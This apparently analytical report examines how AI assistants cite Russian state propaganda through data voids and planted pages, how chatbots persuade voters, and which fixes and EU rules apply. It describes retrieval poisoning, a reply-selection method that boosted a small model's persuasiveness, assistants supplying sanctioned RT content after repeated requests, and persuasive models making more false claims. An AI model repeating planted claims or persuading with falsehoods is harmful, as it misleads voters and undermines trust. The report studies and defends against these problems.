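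The assistants rarely made clear whose views they were repeating. Of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media, only 5.4% identified them as such. An answer can properly quote Russia's foreign ministry on the treatment of Russian speakers if the reader knows whose view it is, but most people cannot tell that from a link to an unfamiliar domain.

The share of answers citing hostile sources did not rise before polling day. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this as a sign that the cause was how assistants retrieve pages, not coordinated interference. The steady share is evidence against a last-minute campaign but is equally consistent with a slow one, and Propastop attributes part of the problem to decades of Russian effort to shape what Russian speakers abroad read.

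### The index or the assistant

The language gap could come from the pages available in each language or from how an assistant uses them. Results from Sweden support the first explanation. During the country's 2026 election, a similar study of 13,476 answers found sources linked to hostile states in 20.9% of answers in Russian, compared with 0.1% in Swedish and under 1% in Arabic and Somali. If assistants handled minority languages badly in general, the Arabic and Somali answers should also have cited such sources often. The higher Russian-language rate in Latvia might reflect local outlets such as bb.lv, or different questions.

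ISD's audit fits this explanation. The Russian state is not a dominant publisher in any of the five languages it covered, and the share of answers citing Russian state sources differed little among them. It was 9 of 60 in both French and German, and 12 of 60 in both Spanish and Italian. Many of the state sources cited were in English anyway. In three of the languages, ChatGPT cited the same English-language RT article, which an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

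Yet the assistants differed greatly when they answered the same questions in Russian about Latvia.

| Assistant | Russian-language answers citing a hostile source |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 57.5% |
| Claude | 41.4% |
| Google's AI Overviews | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's search | 16.8% |

When the researchers counted only state-owned sources, the highest rate among the assistants was nearly ten times the lowest. The Russian-language web was the same for every assistant, so its pages alone cannot explain the gap. According to FDD, Claude searches with Brave, Gemini uses Google's own index, and OpenAI has used a mixture of Bing and Google. These different indexes could explain part of the difference between Claude and OpenAI.

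Gemini and AI Overviews make a better comparison because both belong to Google. Gemini cited hostile sources almost three times as often as AI Overviews, which suggests that much of the difference arises after indexing, in the queries each product generates and the results it selects. But the two products may not have access to the same pages, because publishers can block Gemini's crawler and still appear in ordinary Google search.

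FDD makes a broader version of this argument. State media are free to read and allow crawlers, while 71% of major news sites block AI systems from fetching their pages to answer questions, according to a BuzzStream study that FDD cites. This can leave assistants with few reliable sources on topics where ordinary searchers can find them. In one case, Claude cited a Pravda site for the latest casualty figures from Ukraine, and FDD found no Pravda page in Google's first 100 results for the same question. The comparison is suggestive, but Claude does not search Google, so the page might have ranked higher on Brave.

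Two further observations show how much a product's rules can limit its use of Russian state media. Shortly before the Latvian election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, which Propastop takes as a possible sign of a change in its search or filtering. In RSF's tests in June and August 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied headlines, summaries and word-for-word excerpts from RT and Sputnik on request. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Meta AI refused throughout, so a company can enforce the EU's ban. The users in RSF's tests knew what they were asking for, so the tests measured compliance with sanctions rather than deception. Refusing a request that names RT is also easier than recognising an RT article on an Azerbaijani website.

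The Latvian figures allow a rough estimate of how much each cause matters. If every assistant had matched OpenAI's rate, the share of Russian-language answers citing a hostile source would have halved, from 34.6% to 16.8%. If questions in Russian had led to hostile sources only as often as questions in English, the share would have fallen by 72%, to 9.8%. These reductions overlap, and the English figure also depends on how assistants choose sources. But even OpenAI's assistant, which had the lowest rate of the four, cited hostile sources more often in Russian than the average assistant did in English, so matching its source selection would narrow the gap between the languages but not close it.

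An assistant could also search in Latvian when someone asks about Latvia in Russian, then translate what it finds. Repeating the same 54 questions with Latvian search queries would show how much of the gap comes from searching in Russian. Running the questions through Google and Brave in Russian would show how many of the hostile pages an ordinary searcher would have seen.

Rankings of assistants deserve caution because they change from one audit to another. Gemini never cited a Pravda site in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and cited the fewest Russian state sources in ISD's audit, but it was the worst of four assistants for Russian speakers asking about Latvia. The order also changed with the measure within Greene and Shapiro's audit. Gemini did best on citations, with none to Kremlin domains, while Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective when presenting it, and ChatGPT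 rarely agreed with the Kremlin's position.

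## Producing false content and persuading in conversation

In the audits, people wrote the propaganda and assistants repeated it, but propagandists can also use language models to write false articles or argue with voters one at a time. Early worries were mostly about the writing of false articles. *Sword and Shield* (Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quotes the researcher Renée DiResta, who argues that social media had already made distribution free and that "generative AI takes the cost of generation to zero".

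### Whether false content was ever scarce

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) reply in *Misinformation reloaded?* that making false content easier to produce changes little, because it was never scarce. Anyone could already make up a story, and most false posts went unnoticed. More false content would matter only if many people wanted falsehoods they couldn't find, and the researchers see no sign of that. The average internet user in a wealthy democracy reads very little misinformation, while a small, very active group reads most of it. People in this group have no special access to misinformation, but they look for it because they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Even if posting is free, getting noticed is still hard because AI doesn't give people more time to read.

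They also doubt that better-written falsehoods would change much, because reliable content is far more common. They cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. They concede that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media.

Simon and Altay (2025) revisited the argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)* after the 2024 elections and could identify no national vote that the predicted wave of AI deception had swung. They argue that a video's source matters more than its quality, so a blurred clip shared by the BBC is more convincing than a sharp one from a stranger. They allow that AI-written content could have more effect in a data void, but see no reason why it would do better there than other content.

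This argument is strong for people who choose what to read, but weaker for people who ask an assistant. Guerra and colleagues planted pages written by ChatGPT that had no audience and met no demand, yet the pages appeared in 31% of answers. An assistant can read a page that no human has visited, so limited human attention does not protect its users in the same way.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped develop the idea of marginal risk, checked the claim about scarcity against actual cases. Their study for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, covers every use of AI that WIRED magazine recorded in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned version to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a similar fake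 made without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

Cruder methods were also far more common. In the United States, fact-checkers at the News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos, as AI-generated fakes. Somebody cut the word "not" from a recording of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

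The best-known deepfake of that year was a recorded phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Its maker said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. An impersonator would have charged more, but the saving was trivial next to the $6 million fine the consultant then faced. It would matter more to someone who needs many different fakes. At a hypothetical $200 each, a thousand would cost $200,000 without AI and $1,000 with it. Kapoor and Narayanan priced fakes one at a time, so their estimate is of little use for judging operations that depend on large numbers. WIRED's list also includes only the cases that somebody noticed.

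*Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews in Taiwan and India, disputes the emphasis on cost and distribution. The influencers and political consultants it describes often used AI in obvious or flattering ways, because an undisclosed deepfake could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. If so, deceptive deepfakes are rare partly because people fear the consequences, a fear that a foreign intelligence service may not share.

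### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence about volume comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word, largely from RT and the far-right site The Gateway Pundit. After that date, it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators carelessly left some of the model's notes in the articles, including a statement that the article took a cynical tone about the US government and NATO, and scores for the importance of source articles, presumably to help choose which ones to use.

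Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers left out two quiet months just before the change; including them would have made the increase look larger. The site also drew on a wider range of sources and wrote more about crime and guns, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

They then showed 880 American adults articles about Ukraine, using ten from before the change and ten from after. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

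An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found that 24.4% of people who had read nothing about a propaganda claim agreed with it, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Even GPT-3, now a very old model, was almost as persuasive as human propagandists.

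DC Weekly is a single site with no comparison group, and its operators may have changed other things in September 2023. The increase is also puzzling if AI mainly saves writing time, since copying an article takes almost none. Perhaps the model helped more by choosing stories and giving mainstream articles the slant the operators wanted, which a copied Fox News report would have lacked.

DC Weekly does show how unread articles can be useful. The site helped to spread more than a dozen carefully invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Members of Congress and tens of thousands of social media accounts repeated the yacht story. The routine articles probably made the site look like a real newspaper, so a lack of demand for them would not have mattered much. But the stories that spread were few and carefully made, which is consistent with Simon and Altay's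 view that volume alone does not attract an audience.

Rewriting may also help a false story stay in training corpora, because developers remove duplicates. Wack and colleagues searched for passages from the rewritten articles and found no matches elsewhere, so a thousand rewritten versions of the Orlesk story would probably survive better than a thousand copies. Nobody appears to have tested this on a real campaign.

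Cheaper production may also attract new entrants. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence services. The claim is plausible, though Alethea has an interest in it because it sells protection against such firms. According to Lim and colleagues, OpenAI has reported foiling five operations that used its models to write, translate and adapt posts. But that count does not show how many people the operations reached, and Simon and Altay think reach is what is scarce.

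### Political advertising

Campaigns can also use AI to make advertisements. This lowers the cost of producing an ad but not the cost of showing it to voters, which can be very large. Simon and Altay put spending on Google and Meta ads during the 2024 US presidential election at $1.35 billion, and spending on the whole election cycle at more than $15 billion.

Even the ads that voters see seem to have little effect on how they vote. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Another experiment delivered an average of 754 ads to each of 1.7 million persuadable voters over eight months and barely changed their behaviour. A model that makes such ads more cheaply will not have much influence unless it also makes them much more persuasive.

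### Experiments on persuasion in conversation

Persuasion in conversation is more likely to be a risk that language models create themselves. A chatbot can answer each objection as the user raises it, which no ad can do, and it doesn't need a planted web page or a search index to do so.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments so far. The researchers paid 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and instructed the model to persuade them of a position on that issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured the effect as the difference between the two groups'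 final ratings.

The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message (roughly 10 points versus 7). A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises a *Nature* paper in which Lin and colleagues tested conversations about candidates rather than policies. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, mostly among people who initially opposed that candidate, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The researchers ran similar experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland. In Massachusetts, conversations about legalising psychedelic drugs moved people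 by more than 10 points, perhaps because fewer had firm views.

Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the units differ. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 has moved three points and will still vote for Trump.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a more direct comparison from two experiments with 19,145 people. The first randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot and others to a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Both argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that a state charges its residents. The chatbots increased the share of people who agreed by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.6 and 5.9 points, but a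 survey fault left the video blank, so the researchers adjusted a figure from an earlier study to estimate the video's effect.

The chatbots also had more time. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words, several times as many as a speaker can say in a minute. The experiment shows that a conversation is more persuasive than an ad, but not that a model would be more persuasive than a person who talked to voters for as long.

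Researchers also disagree about whether conversation itself makes messages more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear benefit from conversation but only a tiny one from tailoring. Their sample was large enough to detect a difference of three points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

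### What makes a model more persuasive, and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions separately, so they could compare how much each contributed.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
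| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ mainly in post-training, the training done after pre-training. A product update can therefore increase a model's persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power would, whether or not the developer intended it.

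The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the listener. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to move the listener most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. A propagandist could do the same without any company's permission, although collecting tens of thousands of conversations with real people would be expensive.

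Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The share was also 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one.

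The researchers estimated what would happen if somebody combined the most persuasive settings. Such a chatbot would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they began by disagreeing. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in an average condition:

22.1 × 0.297 = 6.6 false claims

5.6 × 0.160 = 0.9 false claims

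The listener would hear roughly seven times as many falsehoods, but the falsehoods do not seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. False claims look more like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. In principle, then, a developer could train a model to be accurate without making it less persuasive.

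Simon and Altay draw some comfort from another experiment, in which a model greatly reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. Perhaps models persuade best when the evidence supports them. But models can also select true facts to support a dubious position, and a listener can't easily notice what the model left out.

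In every country Lin and colleagues tested, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, despite instructions to stick to facts.

The choice of model matters. On immigration, Chen and colleagues found effects ranging from 18.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Instructions that make one model more persuasive can make another less so. The information prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues had used reduced GPT-4.1's average effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Persuasiveness is at least partly model-specific, because it changes with the model even when the web stays the same. Yet all four models in that experiment were more persuasive than the campaign video, so replacing one with another would not remove the risk.

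### Whether people would talk to a persuasive chatbot

All these experiments used paid participants. Simon and Altay point out that nobody knows whether people would engage with the models in the same way without payment, and that those who dislike a model's views may avoid it. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). That could have made them more guarded than ordinary users, or more willing to go along with the exercise.

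Hackenburg and colleagues accept that this is probably the most important limit on their results. In their favour, participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but they continued for seven on average. But people who sign up for paid surveys may be unusually willing to discuss a subject like housing policy with a chatbot.

The most relevant field evidence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). In the summer of 2026, researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to invite them to a chat platform, and 4,423 enrolled, or about one in 1,100. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so anyone who qualified every week had at least 80 over the eight weeks. The hidden persuasion had little effect on participants' political views.

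This experiment kept the payments, but it was much closer to everyday use than a single nine-minute argument. The methods that worked best in the laboratory may be hard to use in secret, because people would notice a chatbot putting 20 facts about immigration into a conversation about dinner. The participants were also more politically engaged than the average voter and may have had firmer opinions. On the other hand, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can influence what people do as well as what they think.

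The enrolment figures also show why reach matters. Suppose a campaign invites a million people to talk to its chatbot and one in 1,100 accepts. If the chatbot moves each of those roughly 900 people by 10 points, the average opinion shifts by 0.009 points. An ad that reached half of the million and moved each viewer by 0.1 points would shift the average by 0.05 points, more than five times as much. These numbers are illustrative, and a cold email from researchers is a poor way to attract users.

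A company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience. Chen and colleagues worry about malicious actors gaining control of such a system, and Grok's unrequested remarks about South Africa showed that one change to an assistant's instructions can reach its users within hours. This is the most serious version of the persuasion risk because the sceptics' argument that attention is scarce does not apply to it. The eight-week experiment resembles this version most closely, and it found only a small effect.

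### AI-written pages as sources for AI

Model-written text can also end up on the web, enter a search index and become a source for an assistant. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often this happens by putting 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four assistants. They could extract text from 19,154 of the 26,266 different pages that the answers cited. The detection program Pangram classified about 16% of those 19,154 pages as AI-written.

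| Assistant | Share of cited pages classified as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 new AI texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages among those cited, and flagged no human-written ones, the true share would be about 23% (0.16 / 0.69). This estimate is rough because some of the 105 articles may have had human authors.

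An AI-written page may still be accurate. Some of the pages that Pangram flagged were on a US government archive of medical research, where scientists may have used a model to polish their English. Others came from Factually, a self-described AI-powered research tool that admits "accuracy is hard". Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check the pages' accuracy, so the 16% is not an error rate.

Almost all the AI-written pages (97%) came from outside the 25 most cited websites, so assistants that search widely for sources are more likely to find them. Copilot spread its citations more evenly across websites than the other three, and ChatGPT concentrated them the most. Copilot had also supplied 28 of the 34 Pravda links in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Its tendency to cite little-known sites may explain both results, although the product may have changed between the two audits.

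The gap between Copilot and ChatGPT shows that source selection matters a lot. But the study did not run the same questions through an ordinary search engine, so it cannot show whether people who use assistants see more AI-written text than people who click links. It also followed the loop for only one step, from an AI-written page to a citation. If someone publishes the resulting answer, another assistant may cite it in turn, as Gemini already does with the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia. An error could then appear on several sites that seem to confirm it. Schuster and colleagues found that repeated text can outweigh a more credible source, so a model might accept the error even though every copy came from the same mistake.

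## What fixes at each point achieve

A fix that removes the harm is also evidence of where the weakness was. A failed fix is weaker evidence, because the idea may have been sound but poorly carried out.

### Blocking sources and blocking claims

In October 2026 GDI tested a fix directly. It first asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about data voids that Kremlin-aligned sites had filled, and analysed 128 answers from each assistant on contested or false claims.

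| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of those, did neither | 12% | 32% |

An assistant may repeat a claim to rebut it, so 70% is not a failure rate. Mistral presented the claim as true in about 34% of all 128 answers, and Claude in about 20%.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. According to GDI, it had not. Mistral answered yes and named Russia's defence ministry as the source, without a caveat. Claude also attributed the claim to the ministry, but said that every report it had found came from Sputnik or TASS, with no independent confirmation.

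The two assistants repeated claims equally often but presented them very differently. This fits the idea that the data void lets a claim into the answer, while the model and its instructions determine how the answer treats it. GDI saw Claude read TASS, RT or Sputnik but never saw Mistral do so, so reading the most notorious sites does not explain Mistral's worse result. But the assistants searched differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model. The gap of 20 percentage points is also imprecise, since the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 34 points even if every answer counts as an independent observation.

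GDI then gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. Yet Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers without the list and 13 with it.

A list like this blocks web addresses, but a claim can reach the model from any page that repeats it. ISD's audit found ChatGPT citing an RT article on an Azerbaijani website, which a list of Russian outlets would have missed. Blocking can also remove a useful clue. Claude could warn readers about Volnoye because the only reports it found of the capture were from Sputnik and TASS. If it had found the same story only on an unfamiliar site, it might not have recognised the source.

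However, 34 answers are far too few to show that the list had no effect on agreement. If the two sets were independent samples, the change in agreement, with its 95% margin of error, would be:

13/34 − 10/34 = 0.09 ± 0.22

The list could therefore have reduced agreement by 14 percentage points, almost halving it, or increased it by 31. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%, GDI would have needed about 290 answers with the list and 290 without. Matching the answers by question might reduce that number somewhat, but repeating the same few questions would increase it. The test shows that a list can keep known sites out of an assistant's search results, but not whether this protects readers.

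A filter can instead screen for the claims themselves. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* describes adding two of the company's datasets to commercial models as guardrails. NewsGuard says this "completely eliminated" false claims from answers to prompts on which the ten leading chatbots had repeated Russian disinformation one time in five. NewsGuard sells such data, and it tested the filters on falsehoods it already knew about. A new story about Orlesk's ambulances would be a harder test, because somebody has to identify a false claim before a filter can detect it.

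The assistant's provider or the operator of its search engine is responsible for either kind of filter, which needs updating as new sites and stories appear.

### Filtering the training corpus

To keep claims out of a model's weights, the developer has to filter the corpus before training. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages.

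Tilde first filtered out text from lists of domains linked to propaganda, many of them banned in the EU. Its developers still found pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words they contain. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

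Blocking known sites removed only part of the problem in GDI's test, and Waight and colleagues' findings about Chinese state media suggest that the part left over can be large.

Deleting whole topics removes propaganda on unlisted sites, but also good journalism. An accurate report of a Russian attack and an article denying it would probably fall into the same topic cluster. The model may then have less information about the war from Russian sources and depend more on the pages an assistant retrieves. Tilde also applied this step only to Russian, while the Pravda network publishes in 47 languages.

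Tilde evaluated the basic model on five benchmarks, which test grammar, reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning. None would show whether the filter made the model less likely to repeat propaganda. The best test would be to train the model again without the filter, but the original training took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. It would take less computation to continue training the finished model on the deleted documents and see whether its answers about Ukraine changed.

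Common Crawl could also filter its archive before developers use it. DFRLab found material there from Pravda sites and from Glassbridge, a pro-China network. Dropping both networks would benefit all of those developers, but researchers who study propaganda would lose a record of it, and copies on other sites would remain.

### Warning readers about a data void

A search engine or an assistant's provider can leave a doubtful page in the results and warn readers that reliable coverage is scarce. Google did this with a banner, but Robertson and colleagues rarely saw it even before it disappeared in 2024. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who saw it believed less of what they read.

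An assistant can give a more useful warning than a fixed banner. In its answer about Volnoye, Claude named the outlets behind the claim and said it had found no confirmation from independent monitors such as the Institute for the Study of War. A reader could use that information to check again a day later.

Whether a reader gets a warning can depend on luck, though. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers fell into four categories:

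- no evidence that Russia had taken the village
- a Russian claim that might be exaggerated
- a Russian claim, with no caveat
- a settled fact

Two people who asked the same question could therefore end up with opposite beliefs. Occasional warnings may even do some harm if readers assume that an answer without one has passed a check.

In the probability chain at the start, a warning lowers the chance that a claim appears unmarked. That chance was 40% for Claude and 80% for Mistral, counting as unmarked every answer that neither flagged nor contradicted the claim. Mistral could halve the number of readers who see an unmarked claim by matching Claude, without any change to the web. The benefit would be smaller if some readers ignored the warnings.

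### Publishing the missing pages

Journalists, fact-checkers and public bodies can fill a void by writing about the topic, which could help every assistant and search engine at once.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* provides the best evidence that publishing accurate pages helps. In its audit, chatbots never cited Pravda sites on widely debunked claims. But the audit compared different topics and did not test what happens when somebody adds a page. Nobody appears to have run such a test, though Guerra and colleagues' method would work well for it. Researchers could leave a planted page online, publish an accurate page on an equally visible site, and ask the assistants again.

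Speed probably matters. According to Pulse-Z, the disinformation expert Nina Jankowicz told the UK parliament that the Pravda network had begun to fill the gap left by other outlets publishing less about Ukraine. She argued that if it does so quickly, the Russian view will be the one that language models cite.

No newsroom could rebut each of the network's 15 million articles, but good public records may make that unnecessary. In one of its eight answers about Volnoye, Mistral found no evidence for the Russian claim because ISW's assessments did not list the village among recently captured settlements. ISW did not have to debunk the story because it regularly records which places have changed hands, and a model can infer from a good record that a missing event probably did not happen. A public register of everything Orlesk's council had sold would counter the ambulance story in the same way,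 and any later story about the town's fire engines. The inference fails if the record is incomplete or out of date.

Good pages do not help if the assistant fails to find or use them, as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found in Latvia and Shah and Ozgur found in their miniature internets. Filling a void with good pages may therefore achieve little unless somebody also improves the assistant.

### Training models to attribute or abstain

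A model's developer can train it to say where a claim comes from, or to decline to answer when the evidence is poor. These habits depend on the model, since Schuster and colleagues found that even models of similar size differed greatly in how often they declined to answer. They also fine-tuned a small model to be less easily swayed by repetition. Developers can also train models to ignore commands hidden in a page, though no defence is complete.

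An answer that attributes a claim to its source can still mislead. Mistral's answer to the question of whether Russia had taken Volnoye was "yes", with Russia's defence ministry named as the source. A reader who skimmed it would remember the "yes". To be useful, the answer also has to make clear that the ministry is a party to the war and that no independent source has confirmed its claim.

Inconsistent attribution also makes an assistant harder to audit. Claude searched the web in two ways during GDI's test, and only one produced citations. The researchers had to read the text of each answer to work out which sources it had used. A regulator who counted only links would have missed some of those sources.

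Abstaining creates a different problem, because it can withhold true reports. When Russia really does capture a village, its defence ministry may be the only source for the first few hours. Suppose the ministry makes 100 claims that nobody else has reported, and 70 are true. An assistant that repeated them all as fact would mislead its users 30 times, while one that always declined to answer would withhold 70 true reports. An assistant that attributed each claim and noted the lack of confirmation would avoid both problems. GDI recommends much the same approach, and sees nothing wrong with using state-aligned or even sanctioned sites if the answer names them and puts their claims in context.

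### Who has to act under EU law

EU sanctions apply to particular publishers, so they have the same limitation as an exclusion list. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but several assistants still supplied their content on request in tests The Insider describes. The sanctions also leave open how much of an RT article an assistant can paraphrase before it is distributing RT.

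The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online services, including search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services that the European Commission designates as very large, which must have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Google Search and Bing were already on the European Audiovisual Observatory's list of services in that category.

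Because ChatGPT can search the web but does not always do so, the European Commission's press release calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Digital Services Act (DSA) defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". They put the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. OpenAI had earlier reported 120.4 million, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*.

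OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. It must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from its service, including risks to elections and public security, and submit to independent audits. It could be fined up to 6% of its global annual revenue (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*). These duties do not make every false answer illegal. OpenAI would have to consider whether data voids endanger an election and take reasonable steps, but the designation does not specify how it should answer a question about Volnoye.

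Some lawyers favoured a different classification. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform, the category that includes social networks. Stan warns that because platforms generally avoid liability for what their users upload, calling ChatGPT a platform would imply that its answers are somebody else's content. That description would fit an assistant that only quoted web pages, but not one that repeats claims in its own voice.

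The designation covers conversation without search least clearly. Stan gives the example of a local election, where asking ChatGPT to name the candidates should fall under the DSA but discussing whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine are more optimistic, because OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and they think the chat function could count as one. Whether it counts matters for disinformation stored in a model's weights, because Waight and colleagues found a pro-China slant in models that were not searching.

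It is less clear how the DSA applies to other assistants. In Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026), a Commission spokesman said that language models needed analysis "case-by-case". The Commission had earlier indicated that a model could fall under the DSA if a company built it into a service that was already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. That reasoning would cover Google's AI Overviews, which are part of Google Search. The August announcement named no other assistant, so it placed no new duties on Claude or Mistral, the two that GDI tested.

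The AI Act requires companies that train general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties come closest to addressing the training route, but a summary cannot show how a particular article affected a model, and the Act does not require developers to filter out propaganda as Tilde did. If one company trains a model and another builds a search assistant on it, the AI Act's duties for models fall mainly on the model's developer, while the DSA's duties for search engines fall mainly on the company that built the assistant. Both companies could be involved when an answer results from a poor source and a model that relies on its sources too readily.

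None of these laws requires anyone to write a reliable page about an obscure village, but they could help show where such pages are needed. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the DSA will let approved researchers request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks and judge whether its remedies work. Researchers could use this access to measure how often people's questions fall into data voids, which outside audits cannot do.
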